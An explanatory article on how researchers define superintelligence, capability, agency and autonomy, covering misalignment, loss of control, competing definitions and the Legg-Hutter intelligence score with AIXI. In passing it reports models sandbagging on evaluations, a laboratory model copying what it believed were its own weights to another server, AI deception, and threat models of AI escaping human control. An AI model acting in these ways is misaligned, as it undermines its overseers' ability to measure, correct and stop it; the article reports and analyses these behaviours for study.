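# Superintelligence and AI autonomy: technical definitions and public metaphors

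## Capability, agency and autonomy are three different properties

In research on artificial intelligence (AI), capability, agency and autonomy are separate properties of a system. Capability is what the system can do when given a task. Agency, or goal-directedness, is the degree to which it chooses actions for their effects on some goal. Autonomy is the degree to which it acts without human involvement. The word "superintelligence" refers to capability alone. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses it to mean, roughly, an intellect that far exceeds human performance in nearly all cognitive domains. Researchers have tried to define these terms with words, formulas and measurable thresholds. Public debate more often uses stories and comparisons, which tend not to distinguish between the three properties.

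Franzen (2026) wrote in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* that a reader of the September 2026 headlines might think AI models were about to wipe out humanity and take over the world. A typical sentence from that debate, "a superintelligent AI escapes and turns on us", contains at least four claims. "Superintelligent" describes capability. "Turns on us" implies that the system pursues a goal and that this goal conflicts with what people want. "Escapes" implies that it acts without people and gets past their attempts to stop it. Any of these claims could be true while the others are false. Franzen's own fear, that some people will use AI to oppress and kill others, requires a capable system and a malicious person, but the system needs no goal of its own.

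### How developers build and test AI systems

A model is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs such as predictions or text. Most current models learn from data, without a programmer writing out the rules. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from the system around it, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, content filters and web access.

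Developers train a model in stages. In pretraining, the first and usually most expensive stage, they run huge amounts of text, images or other data through the model and adjust its weights, the numbers inside it, until it captures the patterns in the data. In reinforcement learning, a later stage, the training process scores the model's outputs and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The score is called a "reward", though it is only a number.

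An AI agent is a model that developers connect to tools, such as a web browser or a program that executes code, and run in a loop so that it takes actions as well as producing text. An evaluation is a systematic test of what a model or system can do, how it behaves or what effects it may have. Models sometimes perform below their ability on tests, which researchers call sandbagging, so a low score does not always mean low capability.

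### Systems that have one property without the others

Chess engines play chess better than any human, but they can do nothing else and act only when told to. Many exchange text commands with the program that displays the board, using a protocol called the Universal Chess Interface (UCI). *Extension of the UCI protocol*, a version that Meyer-Kahlen (2004) posted to a chess programmers' forum, requires an engine to wait for the command "go" before it starts calculating and to stop as soon as possible on the command "stop". A separate option caps the engine's strength at a chosen rating on the Elo scale for chess players. Changing that cap changes the engine's capability but not its autonomy.

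A thermostat has some autonomy but very little capability. It can switch the heating on and off for years without supervision, but it can do nothing else. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) gives it as the usual example of a "simple reflex agent", a device that follows fixed "if this, then that" rules. A chatbot without tools is more capable but less autonomous. It can translate, explain and write code across many subjects, but after each reply it does nothing until the next message arrives.

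| System | Capability | Does it pursue a goal? | Does it act without people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | Superhuman at one game | Yes, within the game | Starts only on command |
| Thermostat | Very low | Disputed | Yes, for years |
| Chatbot without tools | Broad | Disputed | Little: one reply at a time |
| Driverless taxi | Skilled, at driving only | Yes: a safe arrival | Mostly, with remote staff on call |
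| AI agent with tools | Broad | Yes: the task it was given | As far as its users allow |

Expert ratings also show that a more autonomous system is not always more general. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) scored four systems from 0 to 5 on several dimensions. The Waymo driverless car got the highest score for autonomy, 4, but only 2 for generality, the range of tasks a system can handle. ChatGPT-3.5 got 3 for generality and the lowest autonomy score of the four, 2. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, got 1 for generality and 3 for autonomy.

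Kasirzadeh and Gabriel gave AlphaGo a 3 for autonomy because it picks its moves with no human oversight once a game is under way. It still needs people to start and end its games, as the chess engine does, so the score may look inconsistent with the table's entry for that engine. A single number for autonomy doesn't distinguish whether a system starts by itself from whether anyone supervises it while it runs.

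Developers can also set autonomy separately from capability. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that autonomy is a design decision, since even a very capable agent has little of it if it must consult its user before every action. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, by which they mean the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. Agency in this sense grows with the number of tools. An agent that can only call a calculator but runs unsupervised in the background all day has low agency and high autonomy, while an agent with many tools that keeps asking for feedback has high agency and lower autonomy. Their "agency" differs slightly from goal-directedness, because giving a system a web browser widens what it can do towards a goal without making it more inclined to pursue one.

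Many researchers still merge autonomy and agency. *Active Inference* (2026) observes that scales of autonomy, such as the levels for self-driving cars, are often used as shorthand for agency. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) explains that it uses the two words almost interchangeably because its experiments vary only autonomy and hold the other components of agency fixed. This is defensible within one experiment, but it causes problems when a reader takes a result about unsupervised systems to be about systems that pursue goals.

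Distinguishing the three properties matters in practice because each can be limited separately. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) attribute the danger to the combination of agency and superhuman capability. Developers can weaken this combination by keeping a system's knowledge narrow, restricting its actions, or limiting how far ahead it plans. The paper's main proposal is a "Scientist AI" that would keep the capability without the agency. It would explain the data it receives and answer questions with probabilities, and its training would give it no goal to achieve in the world.

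They focus most on the risk that agency might re-emerge. A forecast of an election can change the election, so a system that only predicts may still steer events. One of their answers is to ask for predictions about an imagined world in which the system does not exist or has no influence. The proposal at least shows that being very capable and pursuing goals are separate design targets. Whether training can keep them separate at superhuman levels is an open question.

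### Misalignment and loss of control

A system is misaligned when it pursues aims, or behaves in ways, that its developers and users did not intend. Misalignment concerns what a system tends to do, whereas capability concerns what it can do, so even weak systems can be misaligned. The safety report by Bengio and colleagues describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned to reach that location instead of the coin, and nobody could have told the difference from its behaviour during training.

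Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. The safety report lists three conditions for it: the system has the capabilities to undermine human control, it tends to use them that way, and people have deployed it where it has, or can gain, the access and opportunity to cause harm. The third condition depends on human decisions, such as whether to let a system move money, run code or operate a power grid.

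Since all three must hold, the probability of the whole is a product:

P(capability) × P(propensity, given capability) × P(opportunity, given both)

The result can never exceed the probability of the least likely condition, which is a fair reason for caution about dramatic scenarios. But the second and third terms are conditional, and the properties are not independent just because one can occur without the others. The Scientist AI paper by Bengio and colleagues cites theoretical work suggesting that misalignment becomes likely in sufficiently advanced agents. Commercial pressure also gives companies reasons to loosen limits on a system's access. Someone who estimates each condition in isolation and multiplies three small numbers could therefore get a figure that is much too low.

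The safety report sets aside a further possibility, passive loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI so heavily for decisions that they no longer control the outcome. In that scenario, no AI system escapes, and none needs to have aims, hostile or otherwise.

### Four kinds of definition

People disagree over these words partly because their definitions serve different purposes. A verbal definition explains a word in other words and helps people classify cases, but the result depends heavily on the wording. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel collect seven definitions of an AI agent from computer science. The oldest, from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook, covers anything that one can view as sensing its environment and acting on it, including a thermostat. A 2023 definition by Shavit and colleagues excludes thermostats because it requires actions that consistently advance goals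 over an extended period, without anyone having specified the behaviour beforehand.

*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found that "agent" still has no standard meaning. In their definitions, OpenAI stresses that the system accomplishes tasks independently on a user's behalf, while Anthropic stresses that a language model directs its own process and choice of tools.

A formal definition uses mathematics so that researchers can prove results from it. For example, AIXI, defined by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, is an exact description of an agent that would choose optimally across every environment a computer could simulate. Nobody can build this agent because it would require a calculation that no computer can complete, but it serves as a reference point for theory.

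An operational definition specifies a measurement, so that two laboratories can compare results. Lassiter and Bent give a standard one for navigation, "success weighted by path length":

SPL = (1/N) × Σ Sᵢ × ℓᵢ / max(pᵢ, ℓᵢ)

N is the number of test runs. Sᵢ is 1 if the agent reached its destination on run i and 0 if it did not, ℓᵢ is the length of the shortest route, and pᵢ is the length of the route the agent took. An agent that covers 20 metres when the shortest route is 10 scores 0.5 for that run. If it fails the next run, its average over the two is 0.25. The test is valuable because anyone can repeat it, but it is narrow, since the score is the same whether the agent worked alone or with an engineer watching every step.

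A legal definition determines who has which duties, and lawmakers may depart from technical usage as far as they like. The European Union's AI Act uses "systemic risk" for a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. The *International AI Safety Report* uses the same phrase for risks that come from changes in behaviour, organisations and society, rather than directly from what the models can do. In the United States, the executive branch has officially called all AI "Super Intelligence" since September 2026, whatever its level of ability. A statement can be correct under one definition and false under another, so readers need to know which kind of definition it uses before judging it.

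### Metaphors and anthropomorphism

A metaphor describes one thing, the target, in terms of a more familiar thing, the source, so that features of the source suggest features of the target. In "Copilot", the name of Microsoft's AI assistant, the source is the second pilot in a cockpit and the target is a piece of software. Feng and colleagues consider the metaphor apt for their lowest level of autonomy, at which the user stays in charge and the software helps on request. The comparison is accurate in that respect, but a human copilot is also qualified to land the aircraft alone and shares legal responsibility for the passengers, and neither feature applies to the software. Each feature a metaphor suggests is therefore a claim that can be checked separately.

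The word "escapes" works the same way. It compares a model to a prisoner or caged animal, which leaves its cage empty when it gets out, but a model is a file, and copying it leaves the original in place. In a laboratory study that the safety report cites, a model copied what it had been told were its own code and weights to a new server. Recapturing an escaped animal has no simple equivalent for a copied file.

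Anthropomorphism is the description of a non-human thing as having human thoughts, feelings or motives. Adewumi and colleagues consider it normal and attribute it to an innate human tendency. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel cite 1994 work by Nass and colleagues, which found that people apply social rules to computers even when they are fully aware that they are dealing with machines. Researchers also use anthropomorphic terms in technical writing, such as "deception" by AI systems. The safety report defines this as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, without assuming that the system is conscious. A reader who sees the word without the definition will probably assume that the system has a motive.

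Some critics think that attributing agency to AI systems is anthropomorphism. According to *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026), these systems are tools without agency in any meaningful sense, because people set their purposes from outside and any randomness in their output is also a design choice. On this view, talk of machines that "decide" draws attention away from the companies and authorities that build and deploy them. This point about responsibility is sound whether or not AI systems have agency.

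The argument that a system isn't an agent because its purposes come from outside is weaker. Programmers set a chess engine's goal, but the best way to predict its next move is still to ask what would help it win. The disagreement is largely about how strictly to define agency. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) notes that AI researchers apply much looser conditions for agency than people apply to one another, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel explicitly don't require human-like mental states. Under the looser definition, calling a system an agent is a prediction about its behaviour, which observers can test without settling whether the system has a mind.

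## What researchers mean by superintelligence

Definitions of superintelligence differ over whom the system must outperform, at how many things, and by how much. Depending on the definition, the AI systems of late 2026 are close to superintelligence, well short of it, or impossible to classify.

### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The first widely cited definition comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better machines, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was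 "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

That proviso is not part of the definition. Whether a machine outperforms people at every intellectual activity does not determine whether it is docile. Good was hopeful on balance, and he opens the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building the machine early. He puts its value at a "megakeynes", a million times the economist John Maynard Keynes's worth to the world, but grants that the value might be negative.

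Good also answered B. V. Bowden, who had argued on British television in 1962 that building a machine with human intelligence was pointless, since people can already make human brains by having children. Good thought that anyone who could build such a machine could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money. The paper gives no calculation for this estimate, which matters because it assumes that human-level and far-superhuman ability lie close together.

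### Recursive self-improvement

Researchers now use the term recursive self-improvement for the loop in Good's argument: AI systems speed up AI research, which produces better AI systems, which speed up the research again. The argument has a gap. A machine could be a better designer than any person and still fail to design anything better than itself, if each generation is much harder to improve than the one before. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) expresses this as a ratio:

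rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled design effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Self-improvement increases optimisation power, but it leads to an intelligence explosion only if recalcitrance doesn't rise just as fast.

A simple equation shows how much depends on this:

dI/dt = k × I^(1 + a)

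Here I is the ability of AI systems, dI/dt is how fast it rises, k is a constant, and a reflects whether progress gets easier or harder as ability grows. When a is 0, growth is exponential and each doubling takes the same time. When a is negative, each doubling takes longer than the last. When a is positive, each takes less time, and growth is hyperbolic. If a is 1 and the first doubling takes a year, the second takes six months, the third takes three, and so on, so ability in the equation reaches infinity after two years.

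No physical system can grow to infinity. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) call sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption. They note that frictions in finite systems usually flatten growth into an S-curve long before infinity, but nobody knows where that would happen for AI. They estimate that effective computing power, which combines better hardware, larger investment and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year (1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25, rounded down). By their account, the automation of AI research has only just begun, so this decade-long trend provides little evidence about the value of *a*. If each gain in capability takes exponentially more computing power, even tenfold annual growth produces only linear progress.

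### Bostrom's definition and its three forms

*How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". The fields it names are social skills, general wisdom and creativity in science. The intellect could be a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue, and it might or might not be conscious.

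Companies and the scientific community are not superintelligences under Bostrom's definition. They can do things that no individual can, but he did not regard them as intellects, and they are much worse than a single brain at some tasks. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter of the 2014 book, summarises the book's three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A quality superintelligence can carry out intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot, just as people can do things that other animals cannot. It need not be faster than people or better at ordinary human tasks. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. *Collective superintelligence*, an online encyclopedia entry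 based on the book, specifies that the whole must vastly outperform any current cognitive system across many very general domains.

These forms suit different tasks. In the guide's example, a person who worked ten times faster would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching in parallel would find it only slightly sooner than one. Bostrom thought that each form could eventually develop the others, so all three could do the same things in the long run. In the meantime, a very fast system of ordinary quality could still fail at problems that need a new idea.

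### Definitions in warnings and campaigns

People who warn about superintelligence define it by different thresholds. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, apply the term once an AI "exceeds every human at almost every mental task", by any margin. In the same passage, they say they are concerned about AI that is smarter than humanity collectively, a much higher standard. MIRI, the research institute where both work, requires in its essay *The Problem* (2025) that the system substantially surpass humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones. A system that narrowly beat every individual at almost every task would meet the book's definition but might still lose to a well-organised army, so arguments about an AI that outmatches all of humanity don't automatically apply to it.

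Yudkowsky and Soares also describe intelligence in a way that includes something close to agency. On the book's companion website, *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering* divides intelligence into predicting what will happen and steering towards a chosen outcome. The stock market predicts in a narrow domain, and the chess engine Stockfish steers. Good predictors tend to agree because reality provides one standard for predictions, but there is no such standard for steering, since two equally skilled generals can fight for opposite sides.

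Some researchers argue that nobody can build a trustworthy superintelligence that only predicts, because predicting the physical world well sometimes requires experiments, and experiments require planning. This challenges the "Scientist AI" proposed by Bengio and colleagues, which would have superhuman capability without agency. They make a good case that a strong predictor must plan its own inquiries, but they would need a further argument to show that it will also pursue goals beyond those inquiries.

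The best-known campaign document is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely and controllably, and strong public support. The call itself does not define superintelligence, but an introductory note describes leading AI companies' goal as superintelligence that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

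The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), defines superintelligence more loosely, as AI that can outperform all humans at "most" cognitive tasks. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) paraphrases the term as AI vastly more capable than humans. A system that beat everyone at six cognitive tasks in ten would meet the press release's definition but not the introductory note's. In a proposed ban, the choice of definition would determine which systems companies could legally build.

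Some signatories added properties that neither wording contains. The actor Stephen Fry said that superintelligence would by definition be a power that people could neither understand nor control. That prediction may be correct, but it doesn't follow from a definition based on task performance.

### A standard set by organisations

Genewein and colleagues define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system at roughly the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) as one that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. AlphaGo and AlphaFold, which are superhuman at Go and at predicting protein shapes, don't qualify as ASI because each is limited to one domain.

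They illustrate the comparison with a thought experiment in which tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts work on a single problem for ten years, using the technology and knowledge available in 2010. An ASI would reliably do better, in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. With 20,000 experts, it would have to outperform 200,000 person-years of work within a year.

The 2010 limit on tools keeps the standard from rising as better tools improve human performance, a problem that the older definitions ignore. Without the limit, in the extreme case, people could match an ASI at any task by building an ASI and asking it for the answer.

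The report also considers a "human obsolescence" definition, under which a system is an ASI if adding a large group of people to it makes virtually no difference to its performance. The researchers rejected it partly because it could be much harder to meet. If people working with AI continue to achieve more than AI alone, a system could outperform every unaided organisation and still not qualify.

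AI companies use the term more freely. Ammon News' *Wozniak, Branson, and Hundreds Urge Global Ban on AI 'Superintelligence'* calls superintelligence a buzzword, citing Meta, which named its language-model division Meta Superintelligence Labs. In a 2025 letter, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, promised "personal superintelligence" that would help each person pursue their own goals. This phrase describes whom the system serves but sets no level of ability. Later that year, Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman proposed "humanist superintelligence", meaning very advanced AI that always serves people and operates within limits, often in a specific domain such as medicine. His definition includes restricted autonomy and does not require the system to be general.

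Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI". His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and able to work by itself on tasks that take hours, days or weeks. Millions of copies could run at once, each at ten or more times human speed. This definition requires autonomy, unlike most definitions of superintelligence.

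| Definition | Which humans? | How many domains? | By what margin? | Does it include autonomy or self-improvement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Any individual, however clever | All intellectual activities | Far | No; self-improvement is a predicted result |
| Bostrom, 1998 | The best human brains | Practically every field | Much | No |
| Bostrom's collective form | Any current cognitive system | Many very general domains | Vastly | No |
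| Yudkowsky and Soares | Every individual | Almost every mental task | Any | Planning and self-improvement are among the abilities listed |
| 2025 Statement, introductory note | All humans | Essentially all cognitive tasks | Significantly | No |
| 2025 Statement, press release | All humans | Most cognitive tasks | Any | No |
| Genewein and colleagues | Tens of thousands of experts with 2010 technology | Virtually all tasks and domains | Reliably, and about ten times faster | No; self-improvement is one of four possible routes |
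| Amodei's "powerful AI" | A Nobel Prize winner | Most relevant fields | Any | Autonomy, yes |

### Applying the definitions to the systems of late 2026

Mathematics is a good test because proofs are hard to find but others can check them. Genewein and colleagues list several results that AI systems produced in 2026. One is a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. Another is a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about the limits of quantum speed-ups, written for the proof-checking program Lean. OpenAI also released hundreds of AI-generated mathematical manuscripts in one batch. Outside mathematics, AI systems found nearly a thousand flaws that could give a user unauthorised privileges in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system.

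The same report notes that current models are clearly weak at continual learning (acquiring new knowledge after training), tasks with very long inputs, and robust planning. Researchers call such an uneven profile of abilities "jagged".

Current systems do not meet Good's definition, because it requires a machine to surpass every person at every intellectual activity. But the argument for an intelligence explosion requires machines to excel at only one activity, designing better machines. AI systems have already found faster algorithms for multiplying matrices, a basic operation in AI, and improved the circuits of production chips. An intelligence explosion could therefore begin before any machine is ultraintelligent in Good's sense, so a machine's failure to meet the definition is not evidence that an explosion is far away.

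Bostrom's 1998 definition is harder to apply. In mathematics, current systems show the scientific creativity it mentions, but there is no agreed test of general wisdom, and the systems still fall short of "practically every field". They partly meet the description of a speed superintelligence because they can read several books in seconds, but they can't do everything a human mind can. It is unclear whether they show any quality superintelligence. Mathematicians had not found these proofs, but that doesn't show they couldn't have, and people can follow a proof once they have it.

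The Navier–Stokes result resembles the comparison that Genewein and colleagues propose, since an AI system succeeded on a problem that had defeated an entire research field. But the result covers one domain, and their definition requires virtually all domains. Current systems also fall short of the definition in the Statement's introductory note. It is unclear whether they meet the one in its press release, because "most" depends on how cognitive tasks are counted. AI can do a larger share of tasks if proving theorems in algebra, geometry and number theory counts as three tasks than if mathematics counts as one. Yudkowsky and Soares's "almost every mental task" has the same problem, although weak planning makes it difficult to argue that current systems qualify.

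Amodei's "powerful AI" is probably the definition that best fits current systems. AI has moved a program of about 500,000 lines from one programming language to another in under two weeks, the kind of long task Amodei had in mind. Whether current systems are "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner" across most relevant fields depends on whether the test is making a discovery, judging which problems matter, or running a laboratory for years.

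Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, found that whether current systems count as AGI depends on the definition. The paper used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that these systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Definitions based on task performance supported the claim. Definitions based on levels of capability, psychological test profiles or how efficiently a system learns new skills did not, and economic definitions could not settle the question without evidence that AI was replacing workers. Aguilera Briones chose and scored the definitions alone, so the exact results need independent checking, but the definitions clearly disagree in their wording.

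The paper also points out that a phrase such as "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" doesn't specify which humans, which tasks, or what conditions of access and effort. Cost is one such condition, and none of the definitions in the table mentions it. A system that needs $1 billion of computing to produce one proof can meet the same definition as one that needs $1,000. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a $1 billion task would cost about $15,000 after eight years. Far more people could then use the system, although its ability would be unchanged.

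### Objections to the concept

Some critics think intelligence is the wrong thing to measure. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that power, the ability to change one's environment, is what matters. People today have much the same brains as their prehistoric ancestors but vastly more power, because they have better knowledge and tools. AI is one of those tools, so comparing an AI system with an unaided brain is a poor guide to which would prevail. They expect AI to transform society gradually, over decades, and think people can limit how much power they give it.

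The organisational standard partly answers this objection because it compares an ASI with people who have tools and can coordinate. But those tools date from 2010, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor are interested in people who have the latest AI. The human obsolescence definition, which depends on whether people add anything to the system, addresses their point more directly, but Genewein and colleagues set it aside.

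Another reply is that AI systems gain more from better technology than people do. Operators can copy a digital system along with everything it has learned, run it faster, or run many instances in parallel. This matters most if the system can turn its capabilities into power without human help. Finding a thousand flaws in an operating system is a capability, and it becomes power when someone, or the system itself, has the access and opportunity to exploit them. The objection is therefore a good argument against assuming that a superintelligent system would be unstoppable, but it gives no reason to think that superhuman capability is impossible or harmless.

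Some limits would remain however intelligent a system became. *The Power of Intelligence*, an online essay, argues that some tasks have a ceiling not far above human performance. People already play noughts and crosses almost perfectly, and there is a limit to how well a human brain's behaviour can be predicted. Genewein and colleagues note that an ASI would still have to wait for experiments it couldn't simulate, and that moving matter takes time and energy. They stress that these limits don't settle practical questions, such as whether an ASI could cure ageing. A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book treats whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity as an open question. A definition of superintelligence can't answer that, because the outcome also depends on the world in which the system operates.

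Another criticism concerns who benefits from the word. *The Politics of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay in the magazine *Noema*, treats talk of a future superintelligence as a political device that diverts attention from the harms of existing AI and strengthens the authority of the companies that claim to be building it. Company usage gives this criticism some support. The phrase "personal superintelligence", for example, makes a product sound momentous without naming an ability that anyone could test.

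People campaigning to prohibit superintelligence use the same word as the companies, and Good defined the idea decades before there was an AI industry to promote. Whether a system meets a definition doesn't depend on the motives behind that definition. Aguilera Briones argues that if the author of a criterion for AGI profits from a particular verdict, the criterion is not thereby false, but it is less suitable as a public standard. He therefore recommends examining who wrote a definition, who certifies that a system meets it, and who may revise it.

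## Defining intelligence with a formula

A formula can specify which tasks count towards intelligence and how much each one counts, which phrases such as "almost every mental task" leave open. The best-known formula is the Legg-Hutter score, which measures an agent's expected success across every task that a computer could simulate and gives simpler tasks more weight. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) begins with ten existing definitions of human intelligence, most of them by psychologists. These all describe an individual who deals with an outside world, can succeed or fail there, and doesn't know in advance what that world contains. Legg and Hutter summarised them by saying that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", then expressed each part of that sentence mathematically.

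### Building the score

The agent and its environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. The agent can be anything that chooses actions based on what has happened so far, including a person pressing buttons. The environment defines the goal by determining which actions bring reward.

In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and earns a reward if it is right. With fair coins the best guess is one head, which is correct half the time. If the coins are biased, an intelligent agent should notice this after a few rounds and change its guess.

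The value V(π, μ) is the total reward that an agent π can expect to collect in an environment μ. To keep this total finite, the definition admits only environments where the total reward is at most 1. The coin game would meet this condition if a correct guess earned 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third, and so on. An agent that always guesses one head then has a V of 0.5 with fair coins. If each coin lands heads 90% of the time, that agent's V drops to 0.18, while an agent that switches to guessing two heads after the first round gets 0.495. Agents that learn quickly do better because the rewards are larger in early rounds.

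The next step is to combine the results from all environments. There are infinitely many, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter weight them by Kolmogorov complexity, K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given string of symbols. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K, because a very short program can print it in a loop. A long random string has a high K, because no program much shorter than the string itself can produce it. K(μ) is the complexity of a string that identifies the environment μ, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight:

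Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's score, and the sum runs over all computable environments that meet the limit on total reward.

The weights express Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, but its next value is 58. Intelligence tests count 10 as correct, and Legg and Hutter infer that using Occam's razor well is part of being intelligent.

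*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The difficulty is real, since the four numbers fit both rules equally well and the preference for the simpler one must come from something other than the data. Legg and Hutter accept that the preference can lead to failure. They imagine a questioner who gives a player $10 each time the player says "yes", then shoots the player for saying it in the thirteenth round. "Yes" was still the intelligent answer, given what the player knew. The score therefore measures how well an agent chooses on average across possible worlds, weighted by how likely each world is assumed to be.

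### AIXI and the upper limit

A narrow system scores badly on this measure. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, would get a high V in one fairly complex environment and a very low V elsewhere. Legg and Hutter argue that it would score lower than a crude learning program that only keeps a table of which actions have brought rewards. That program would improve if it stored more of its history, and improve further if it planned ahead. They illustrate planning with a playground slide, where resting at the bottom brings a small reward in every round and climbing brings none until the agent slides down. Over the first two rounds, resting yields about 0.05, while climbing and then sliding yields 0.25. An agent that considers only the next reward will still stay at the bottom.

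AIXI, the theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, gets the highest possible score. It starts by treating every computable environment as a hypothesis about where it is, with simpler environments more probable. After each observation, it uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of the hypotheses that predicted the observation well and lower the probability of the others. It considers every possible course of action, calculates the reward it can expect from each across all the remaining hypotheses, and takes the first step of the best one. It needs no separate rule for exploring, because it tries something unfamiliar whenever the information is likely to bring enough reward later.

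AIXI is the theoretical upper limit of superintelligence in the sense that no agent can have a higher score, though other agents can beat it in particular environments. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) remarks that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, because AIXI starts with no knowledge of Earth, whereas Google's driving system starts with a great deal. Genewein and colleagues add that AIXI is a learning method, so a fair comparison with a trained model would first give AIXI the same training data. Even then, a specialised method could do better on a particular set of tests, and AIXI is certain to win only as the set grows towards all computable tasks.

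### How the reference machine can change the ranking

Suppose there are only three environments. Agent A is excellent in the simplest one and poor in the other two, while agent B is mediocre in the simplest and excellent in the others.

| Environment | A's reward | B's reward | K on the first machine | Weight | K on the second machine | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
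| 2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 2 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 3 | 0.125 | 4 | 0.0625 |

With the first set of complexities, B has the higher score:

A: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.125 × 0.2 = 0.525

B: 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.125 × 0.9 = 0.5875

B wins because it is good at more things. But the length of a program depends on its language, so the definition of K has to specify a reference machine, an idealised computer that runs the programs. On a second machine, environments 2 and 3 each take one more bit to describe. A now scores 0.4875 and B about 0.419, although neither agent has changed. B leads only when the combined weight of environments 2 and 3 is more than four-sevenths that of environment 1.

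Legg and Hutter knew about this problem. Switching machines adds at most a fixed number of bits to any program, the length of a translator from one machine's language to the other's. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machines were simple. But a ten-bit translator can change a weight by a factor of about a thousand.

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that the choice of reference machine can have a drastic effect. They constructed one that gives most of the weight to a world that behaves normally while the agent follows a chosen policy, but gives no further reward once the agent departs from it. A version of AIXI that starts with these weights will follow the policy as long as it expects more than some tiny reward from doing so. It cannot discover that the penalty isn't real, because it would have to depart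 from the policy to test it. If the policy predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly, this AIXI will also get only a third right, which is worse than guessing at random. Leike and Hutter call such a set of starting weights a "dogmatic prior".

If its policy is bad enough, an AIXI of this kind scores almost as low as any agent can when an ordinary machine sets the weights. Conversely, any policy that a computer can carry out, even doing nothing, scores almost as high as possible if the machine is chosen to suit it. Hutter, who helped create the score, and Leike conclude that AIXI is optimal only relative to a choice of machine.

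One reply is that these machines are contrived and that a natural machine would give sensible rankings, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of "natural". According to Leike and Hutter, Markus Müller tried to identify natural machines by how easily they simulate one another, but the attempt failed because the calculation has no stable solution. Another idea is to accept only machines with short translators to and from a standard machine, but then someone has to choose the standard. Even a dogmatic machine can have a very short translator in one direction. For example, if the agent obeys whenever it expects a reward above 0.01, programs for the ordinary machine need at most seven extra bits to run on the dogmatic one.

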